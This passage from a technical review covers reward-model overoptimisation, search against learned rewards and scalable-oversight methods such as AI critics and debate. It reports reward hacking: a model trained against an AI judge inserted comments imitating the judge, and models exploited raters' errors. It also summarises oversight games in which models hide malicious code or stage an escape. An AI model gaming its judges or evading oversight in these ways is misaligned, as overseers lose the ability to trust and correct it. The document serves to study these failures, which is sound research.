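Expertise probably helps, although Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers did worst on the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise, which is where knowledge should matter most. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something odd about GPT-4o that did not show up in the user trial. Even experts run out of time to check long answers, which is one reason researchers want AI critics to help them.

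None of the three reliably prevents sycophancy, because a rater can know that an answer is wrong and still rate it highly for its warmth. Developers can instead have someone other than the user judge the answer, tell raters to put accuracy first, or ask users again once they know how the advice turned out.

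## How fast search exploits errors in a learned reward

Errors in a learned reward do more damage when a search uses it. A single random answer will rarely be the one the reward model overrates most, but best-of-1,000 can return that answer whenever it is among the thousand. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction where bidders estimate what an item is worth. The winner is usually someone who overestimated it, and so pays too much. Searching through more answers makes the winning score a worse guide to quality, but doesn't always make the answers worse.

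### Measuring the decline

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation but had rarely measured it, because each point on a curve takes many human verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model and whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models.

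The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain in quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model, and the researchers fitted them separately for each method. They found the formulas by trial and error rather than from theory, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

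Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = α / β = 4. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n, converts these distances into numbers of candidates:

| Candidates | KL divergence | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
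| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Sampling 16 answers gives 90% of the possible gain, and going from 148 answers to 1,000 loses only 5% of it. With a reward model like this one, overoptimisation is a small risk for a developer who samples a few dozen answers.

Reinforcement learning can reach the decline with much less extra effort. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so doubling it took about twice as many steps, whereas doubling d from 2 to 4 with best-of-n takes about 160,000 times as many candidates. But values of d aren't directly comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach its peak gold score, which was slightly higher than that of best-of-n.

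Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak in answer quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not help, but four times as many comparisons did. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

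Methods without a separate reward model follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

The gold model's labels always favored the answer it scored higher, so they contained none of the errors that human raters make through inattention. Its scores also counted as true quality, so the experiment left out cases where raters misjudge an answer. With real raters, true quality could start to fall while their approval was still rising, as it did in the shopping experiment with immediate feedback.

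### When quality has to fall

A constant error in the reward is harmless, and random error unrelated to quality usually slows progress without causing a decline. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in score is then a real gain in quality, however high the score, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points better than average.

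The decline that Gao and colleagues found therefore needs another explanation. They suspect that optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

Rare but very large errors are another possible cause. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially as they get larger, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get a very high reward while barely differing from the original policy.

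Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains more than 10 points of reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it still gains more than 10 points, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so their true quality has hardly changed. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of about 50.

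Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple model of search, in which the program picks at random from answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, average quality eventually falls back to that of an ordinary answer as the threshold rises. If their tail is instead light enough, quality keeps improving for as long as better answers exist.

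The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution. The researchers also searched directly for text with an extreme score. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward but 13 to the KL divergence, because the text was so improbable. They could not search all possible texts, but the evidence suggests that the tails are light.

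Even when errors are light-tailed, quality can still fall if the errors depend on an answer's quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the scores are exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. A strong enough search then returns overrated middling answers, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence of this kind explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

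A reward model with a low average error can still lead to a large loss. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in the worst case, the loss from best-of-n grows with the square root of the product of n and the reward model's mean squared error, up to a limit. For example, suppose a reward model is exact except for one bad answer in 100, which it overrates by 1 point. Its mean squared error is 0.01, and best-of-100 will draw the bad answer 63% of the time. A second reward model that overrates one answer in 10,000 by 10 points has the same mean squared error. Best-of-10,000 will draw that answer about as often, but the loss can be ten times as large.

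Khalaf and colleagues argue that as n grows, true quality under best-of-n either rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Their theorem claims at most one turning point for any true reward, which is too general, because some true rewards produce two. Suppose the highest-scoring 0.01% of answers are excellent, the rest of the top 1% are worthless, the next 29% are excellent and everything else is worthless. One draw gives an excellent answer 29% of the time, and best-of-10 does so 88% of the time. The figure falls to 10% with a thousand draws and rises again to 63% with ten thousand. One turning point may still describe many reward models reasonably well, but developers need to measure true quality at the search budget they plan to use.

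### Search guided step by step

A search that selects at every step can drift much faster than best-of-n. Suppose an answer has ten steps, and the program writes four versions of each and keeps the one with the highest score. This takes about as much text as four complete answers. Each choice can add 0.64 to the KL divergence, so ten choices can add 6.4. Best-of-n needs about 1,600 candidates to reach that. The program also relies on the scoring model at every step, which gives it more opportunities to make a mistake.

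In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared guided search with best-of-n on 500 competition maths problems, using Google's PaLM 2. They first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels, but even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspect this was because GPT-4, not PaLM 2, had written the solutions in the dataset. They then trained a process reward model on automatic labels instead, which they generated with PaLM 2 using Math-Shepherd's method.

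With a small budget, beam search did much better than best-of-n. With a larger one, its advantage shrank, and it often fell behind. To see why, the researchers sorted the problems into five levels, according to how often PaLM 2 solved them unaided. They then raised the budget from 4 to 256 answers:

- On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not.
- On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-n.
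- On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

On easy problems, the process reward model's judgements are mostly right, so a stronger search has less room to improve the results and mainly amplifies the remaining errors. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps that added no information, while others were only one or two steps long. Policies trained on step rewards learned to exploit them in similar ways. On harder problems, PaLM 2 seldom found a right answer on its own, so even imperfect guidance helped.

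Snell and colleagues also tried looking up to three steps ahead before scoring each branch. This generally did worst for a given amount of computation, even though looking ahead should make the scores more accurate. The extra steps used computation that could have produced more answers, and the researchers think the stronger search also exploited errors in the scores more. By choosing the method according to a problem's difficulty, they could nearly match best-of-n with a quarter of the computation.

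Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, instead measured whether at least one of the sampled answers was correct. This measure suits tasks where a reliable checker can pick out the correct answer, such as formal proofs. It is less informative about a chatbot that has to choose one answer without such a checker.

One study tested two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. On GSM8K, beam search with a process reward model led plain sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each produced one answer. By 16 answers it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. Beam search did worse even though it generated eight versions of every step for each answer it kept.

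The researchers traced the failures of a similar search that used a value model trained on final answers. They had the policy finish each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures, the search had valid partial solutions at some step but discarded all of them. In the rest, the policy produced no valid partial solution at some step. Plain sampling avoids the first kind of failure because it never discards partial solutions.

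Pruning did more damage on hard problems, where few partial solutions were valid. With 32 answers, search guided by the value model trailed plain sampling by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and by 24 on the hardest. Snell and colleagues found that guided search helped more on moderately hard problems than on easy ones, but they measured the accuracy of a single chosen answer, which guided search can improve while reducing the chance that at least one of its answers is right.

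Yu and colleagues found that choosing branches partly at random, with higher-scoring branches still more likely to survive, reduced the damage. This raised the chance of keeping at least one valid branch at each step by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and by 5 to 12 points on problems from a difficulty level missing from the training data. The researchers did not test how much this improved the final answers.

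How much a wider search helps depends heavily on the scoring model. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same beam search with two kinds of score on 5,975 questions from maths, science, medicine and logic. One score was perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the language model, and the other came from a process reward model. A beam of width 4 considers 16 candidates per step, and a width of 1 means no selection.

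| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Dalal and colleagues explain this with a model in which one candidate is right and all the others are equally wrong. If the right one is better by Δ and random noise in the scores has a standard deviation of σ, they estimate the largest useful number of candidates as

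1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The result is about 3 when Δ is σ, 8 when Δ is 2σ, and 91 when Δ is 3σ. A modest improvement in the scoring model can therefore justify a much wider search.

The formula estimates when the best-scoring wrong candidate will, on average, outscore the right one. Under the model's assumptions, search beyond this point is still no worse than picking a candidate at random, because the right candidate is more likely to win than any single wrong one. The drop for Llama and Mistral therefore suggests that perplexity is biased towards some wrong answers, not just noisy. Developers can also run a short trial to check for narrow margins between the top two candidates, without using the formula or knowing the right answers. On biology questions scored by perplexity, the top two were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections, so small differences decided many of them.

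*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy levelled off or fell as the beam widened, even for the larger reasoning models GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

### Limiting the drift

The standard defence in RLHF is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early. Quality depended on how far the policy had moved from the original, with or without the penalty. The researchers warn that other training settings might give a different result. Kwa and colleagues' example shows a more basic limit of the penalty, since a policy can exploit rare, enormous errors in the reward while barely increasing its KL divergence.

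Capping the reward prevents that exploit, but it can create a new error. For example, if developers cap the rewards of an AI system that trades shares, the system may have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. Correcting the reward for a known bias may not be enough either. When the study of direct preference optimisation added a correction for length, overoptimisation remained and may have become worse.

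Fresh human feedback, which OpenAI's summarisation project also used, is a more promising defence for training. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model on new comparisons before each round, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. With β = 0.25, four rounds would add about 0.35 × d. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

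With best-of-n, developers can draw fewer answers or make the choice less strict. Soft best-of-n picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, it returns the top one 67% of the time. Raising λ makes the choice less random and closer to ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of answers, which comes very close to the RLHF optimum without any training. Their program for choosing the settings, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with known true quality. If developers have only raters' verdicts, it will find the settings that produce the answers raters like best.

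Other versions of best-of-n limit how much more likely the search can make any answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) introduced one that uses chi-squared divergence and has strong guarantees for average reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) note that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in practice. They prove that ordinary best-of-n is optimal for winning pairwise comparisons if the reward model ranks typical pairs well. The chi-squared version can do far worse at winning these comparisons.

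Ordinary best-of-n still gets worse if n is too large. The performance of a proposed new version provably does not decay as n grows. This version penalises the search when it makes an answer more than M times as likely as under the original policy. Suppose M is 100 and the reward model badly overrates an answer that the policy writes once in 100,000 attempts. Best-of-n with a million draws would almost certainly return that answer. If the search strictly obeyed the limit, users would see it at most once in 1,000 responses, however many answers the program drew.

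The guarantee covers wins, and Whitfill and Slocum pointed out that wins do not measure how much each improvement matters. Sriraman and Block also show that a reward model can rank typical pairs well without ensuring a high average reward.

### Pessimism about unusual answers

A limit on drift treats all unusual answers alike, although a reward model may judge some of them well. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower an answer's score when the reward model seems to be on unfamiliar ground. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network meets an unusual answer, its predictions are less accurate, and the size of its error becomes a penalty:

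cautious score = learned reward − λ × prediction error

The researchers tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems, so the other two tests also measure how well the method transfers. In each cell, the first figure is the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, and the second is the accuracy with 512.

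| How the program chose an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Learned reward with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But choosing the most typical answer without using the learned reward (last row) did better on two of the three tests than combining typicality with the reward, so part of the benefit may have come from relying less on a poor reward model. Pessimism could also do more harm on tasks where the best answer is unusual, such as a surprising proof or AlphaGo's move 37.

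### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers can also use several reward models, known as an ensemble, and average their scores. If the models' errors are independent, an answer that one model scores too high is unlikely to score too high with the rest. But reward models trained on similar data often make the same errors, and averaging cannot remove an error they all share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for search. For J judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the error variance of their mean score is

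variance for one judge × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five independent judges would leave 20% of one judge's variance. If the judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging leaves 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, or 68%. At that correlation, adding more judges can never reduce the variance below 60% of one judge's.

Afrin and Shihab also limit how much the winning score can overstate true quality. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, then with K candidates the expected overstatement is at most

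average error + √(2 × error variance × log K)

For one judge whose errors average zero and have a variance of 1, the limit is 2.1 points with 10 candidates, 3.7 with 1,000 and 4.8 with 100,000. It grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The worst-case loss from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* grows much faster, with the square root of the number of candidates, because it allows for rare, enormous errors that this limit excludes.

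With 1,000 candidates, using the five correlated judges instead of one lowers the limit on the overstatement from 3.7 to 3.1, the same as for one judge and about 110 candidates. By this measure, five judges offset a ninefold increase in the search budget. The limit does not by itself mean that true quality will fall.

The errors of real judges can be highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Dividing 9 by 1 + 8 × 0.39 gives about 2.2, so the panel was equivalent to roughly two independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of similar but independent judges.

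All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The first five judges provided about 90% of the panel's independent information. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel in any of Kohli's tests, even when the method could use the correct answers. The verdicts of 100 people per item determined which answer counted as correct, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences. The judges also faced a fixed set of items, whereas a search would select answers that all the judges overrate.

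Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles in a small search, with five judges scoring 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, while a perfect judge would have found one for 37%. On average, the full ensemble chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, and it overstated quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

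Disagreement between judges can reveal mistakes that only some of them make, but not mistakes they all share. If all five judges overrate an answer by 2 points, their scores agree exactly as they would if the answer really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can tell these cases apart from the judges' scores alone. In RLHF, several reward models trained on the same comparisons could all prefer the fluent medical summary with the wrong dose.

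Detecting an error shared by the whole ensemble requires outside evidence. If developers compare the ensemble with one stronger judge, that judge's random mistakes look like shared errors. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. They recommend measures that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models may make the same mistakes.

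## Whether AI assistance can keep human judgement adequate

An exact checker can expose an error shared by a whole set of reward models, but many tasks have no such checker, so developers have to rely on people. Some researchers expect RLHF to fail, perhaps catastrophically, when AI systems reason better than the people who rate them. Others think that even then it can keep working for some time if AI systems help the raters.

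### Why sceptics expect raters to be outmatched

Random mistakes by raters do little harm. A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, argues that raters' errors are systematic rather than random. The best predictor of what raters will say also predicts their mistakes, so predicting their answers more accurately does not remove the problem. He thinks a system that perfectly maximised the reward raters give it would kill them.

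In 2015, Paul Christiano gave the example of a program that learns to predict how a person would label a video. If a video offers the viewer $100 to call it an apple, the program may predict the label "apple", and a strong enough search for apple videos would find that video. A program that had instead learned what apples look like would not label it an apple. Both programs label ordinary videos correctly, so nobody can tell from those videos which one a developer has trained.

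Optimists reply that language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, and that the KL penalty stops RLHF from changing them much. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered in the voice of an invented pessimist, noting that he would not necessarily say all of it himself. The pessimist argues that people err in simple, predictable ways that a model trained on internet text can easily learn, so a small change from RLHF may be enough to make the model exploit those errors. Models seldom bribe or threaten raters, but Wentworth thinks this is only because tricks work better. He recalls a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to get a partner to open their fist. Threats and empty promises failed. One person succeeded by handing over a dollar, and Wentworth succeeded by making his partner think the exercise had ended.

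Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues that a capable model may learn to aim for high ratings. Suppose one model tries to do what its developers want and another tries to get the highest rating. Both get the same reward when raters judge correctly, but the second gets more when raters err, so training favours it. Penalising the tricks that raters notice also teaches the model which tricks they miss.

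Steven Byrnes argues that a judge can't assess a foresighted plan without being able to plan equally well. An AI judge with that ability would have to use it for good ends, so developers would first need the kind of trustworthy system they are trying to build. Raters also can't see what a system would do in a situation that hasn't arisen, such as a chance to copy itself onto the internet. Developers can stage fake opportunities, but Byrnes considers this a useful check rather than a solution.

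The evidence for these arguments is uneven. Experiments have already shown models exploiting raters' mistakes, but the predictions about hidden goals and long-term plans concern systems much more capable than those tested.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defends his early work on RLHF as a first step, while accepting that simple versions will run into trouble and may be unworkable. Around 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. More ambitious methods, including debate between AI systems, need the same machinery, so someone had to get the basic version working. RLHF also lets researchers study failures safely, for example by training a model with weak raters and having stronger ones check the results.

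Christiano finds several gaps in the sceptics' case. He says almost all their arguments apply to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He thinks existing arguments make it plausible that a model would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures, but don't justify being 90% confident rather than 50%. He also thinks RLHF can be improved in fundamental ways, including by giving raters AI assistance. In his view, debate and similar methods could plausibly align mildly superhuman systems.

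Another argument for optimism is that judging work is often easier than producing it. This argument also supports scoring finished answers. Supporters add that the judge can be as capable as the system it judges, and that filters already catch most spam. Byrnes replies that developers built these filters by trial and error, a method he expects to fail with more capable agents.

Like Christiano, Cotra sees human feedback as a foundation for debate and as a baseline for testing other methods. But in 2022 she thought safety researchers should not spend much more time refining human feedback given without AI assistance. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether assistance can work.

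### Critics, debates and smaller questions

An AI critic reads an answer and points out possible flaws before the rater judges it. In the earlier example of a medical summary with the wrong dose, a critic could quote the sentence in the paper that gives the correct dose. The rater then has to check one sentence instead of the whole paper. The method assumes that flaws are easy to confirm once pointed out, and that raters check the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

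In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. Geoffrey Irving, who developed the idea with Christiano and Dario Amodei, told Quanta Magazine that it began as a way to break complex questions into smaller ones. One system gives an answer and reasons for it. The other challenges the claim it rates weakest, the first defends that claim with narrower ones, and they continue until the judge can check the point in dispute. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one is false. If each exchange halves the part in dispute, 20 exchanges are enough to isolate a single step.

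According to the theory summarised in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), debate with perfect play lets a judge with limited computing power settle every problem in PSPACE, a large class thought to include many problems the judge could never solve alone. In practice, debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. A dishonest debater can make a falsehood hard to refute by splitting a claim into parts so that one must be false but nobody can feasibly find which, a tactic that creates what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

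A newer version of debate tries to prevent it. One system, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks the part whose estimate appears furthest off, and the debate continues on that part. The theoretical guarantee that honesty is rewarded holds only under certain conditions. For example, the estimates must be well calibrated, and small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not greatly change the probability of the whole.

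Splitting a judgement into easier ones can also work without a debate, as in Ought's example about iron supplements. The method assumes that people can judge each part and that correct verdicts on the parts lead to a correct verdict on the whole. A dangerous plan may violate the second assumption, because each step can look harmless on its own.

### When people got help

OpenAI tested an AI critic for code review in 2024. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that such critics help people find flaws in code and summaries but also report problems that don't exist.

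Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied people checking facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI checker with a search engine was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote among people was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

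The researchers then tried nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of raters. On the difficult sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. The only group that clearly improved on this, at 73.3%, saw the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. When raters also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Showing raters the AI's arguments for and against the sentence, as in a short debate, made no measurable difference.

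The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who saw the evidence. But in a later round, when raters had more practice and were more accurate without help, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a broader test with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including unsafe plans, deceptive answers and factual questions. Three raters judged each item, and their most common answer was the verdict. In one version, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

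| Kind of help | Overall accuracy, without and with help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% |
| Subtasks | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

Raters became more accurate where the AI was right, which hid their drop in accuracy elsewhere. They corrected Claude's mistakes on 12.7% of all items without help, but on about 7% with its suggestions. They also caught 89.7% of unsafe plans without help, compared with 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

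When the AI's top-ranked suggestion was wrong, raters often missed a correct one, even though they couldn't see the ranking. In such cases in one set of deception questions, only 11% of raters who picked a suggestion picked a correct one. The subtasks often left people little to do. For questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. The comparison was observational, so the AI's help may not explain all the differences.

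These losses matter especially for search. If the helper and the system being judged make similar mistakes, search can select answers that fool the helper, and raters who follow the helper's advice will approve them.

### Debates before AI judges

Most debate experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge, because people are slow and expensive. Elasky and colleagues describe differing results from 2024. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer. Human judges in the same project also did better with debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the gains were weak or absent when the judge had all the information. Some of the benefit Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden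 passage rather than exposing bad reasoning.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports another hidden-passage experiment, in which training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a lone adviser to persuade brought no significant gain. The researcher Julian Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in an earlier experiment had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, which made using a lone adviser look worse than it needed to. The 2024 experiment used a better-calibrated judge, and debate still did better.

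Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this setup with consultancy, using a score out of 100 that weighted correct and incorrect answers equally.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
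|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This error does the most harm in training because it reinforces wrong answers. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

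The researchers think a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, and only if the judge checks its claims. In the two pairings that showed no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can test both conditions before relying on a critic.

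### As the gap in ability grows

A more capable model can be a better critic, but its answers are also harder to criticise. To see which effect is stronger, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tried to thwart another model. In one, the overseer judged a debate. In another, it looked for malicious behaviour that the other model had hidden in a program. The others were the party game Mafia and a simulated escape from an AI company.

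The researchers gave the models separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight, then compared these with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used to measure general ability. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its oversight rating and its opponent's evasion rating. A 400-point lead gives the overseer odds of ten to one in its favour.

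In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the programming game, extra ability helped the evader much more than the overseer, because stronger models more often produced a program that worked as planned, not because they hid its purpose better.

Developers could also oversee a strong model in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain works only if every stage succeeds, so the chances multiply. Adding stages therefore helps only when the oversight game favours the overseer, and only up to a point. Suppose the final model is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds a point to a model's ratings both as overseer and as the model being overseen. If models of equal ability have equal chances, one stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages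 6%. If the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage, one stage succeeds 50% of the time, two succeed 58%, and four succeed 52%.

Engels and colleagues used their fitted ratings to estimate success rates for a gap of 400 points with the best number of stages: 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the programming game and 9.4% for the escape. Debate's rate is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates assume that the stages are independent and that the fitted trends continue. The models were told to play the evader but were not trained to beat their overseers.

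### Optimising against an assisted judge

A critic that helps a judge assess ordinary answers may fail once a search or training run starts looking for answers that survive criticism. Suppose a judge gives a correct program a 70% chance of being right and a polished but broken one 90%. A search guided by the judge returns the broken program. If a critic finds an input that makes the broken program fail, the judge might lower its score to 20%, while a minor objection lowers the correct program's score only to 60%, so the search returns the correct program. But if the critic invents a convincing flaw in the correct program, the search may still choose the broken one.

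Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this with best-of-n in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged the solutions. On programming problems, searching for solutions that the judge rated highly raised its ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline. On logic puzzles, search improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

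Letting the solution's author answer the critique helped on programming and logic but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. On the proofs, giving the author more time to think worked better than debate. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. The main results cover only 28 questions, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test in training. RLAIF replaces the human raters in RLHF with an AI judge. The team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to write solutions to hard maths problems and to criticise them, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 for writing it and 0.25 for criticising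 it.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's, and after 30% of training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on an answer key. The stability may matter more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

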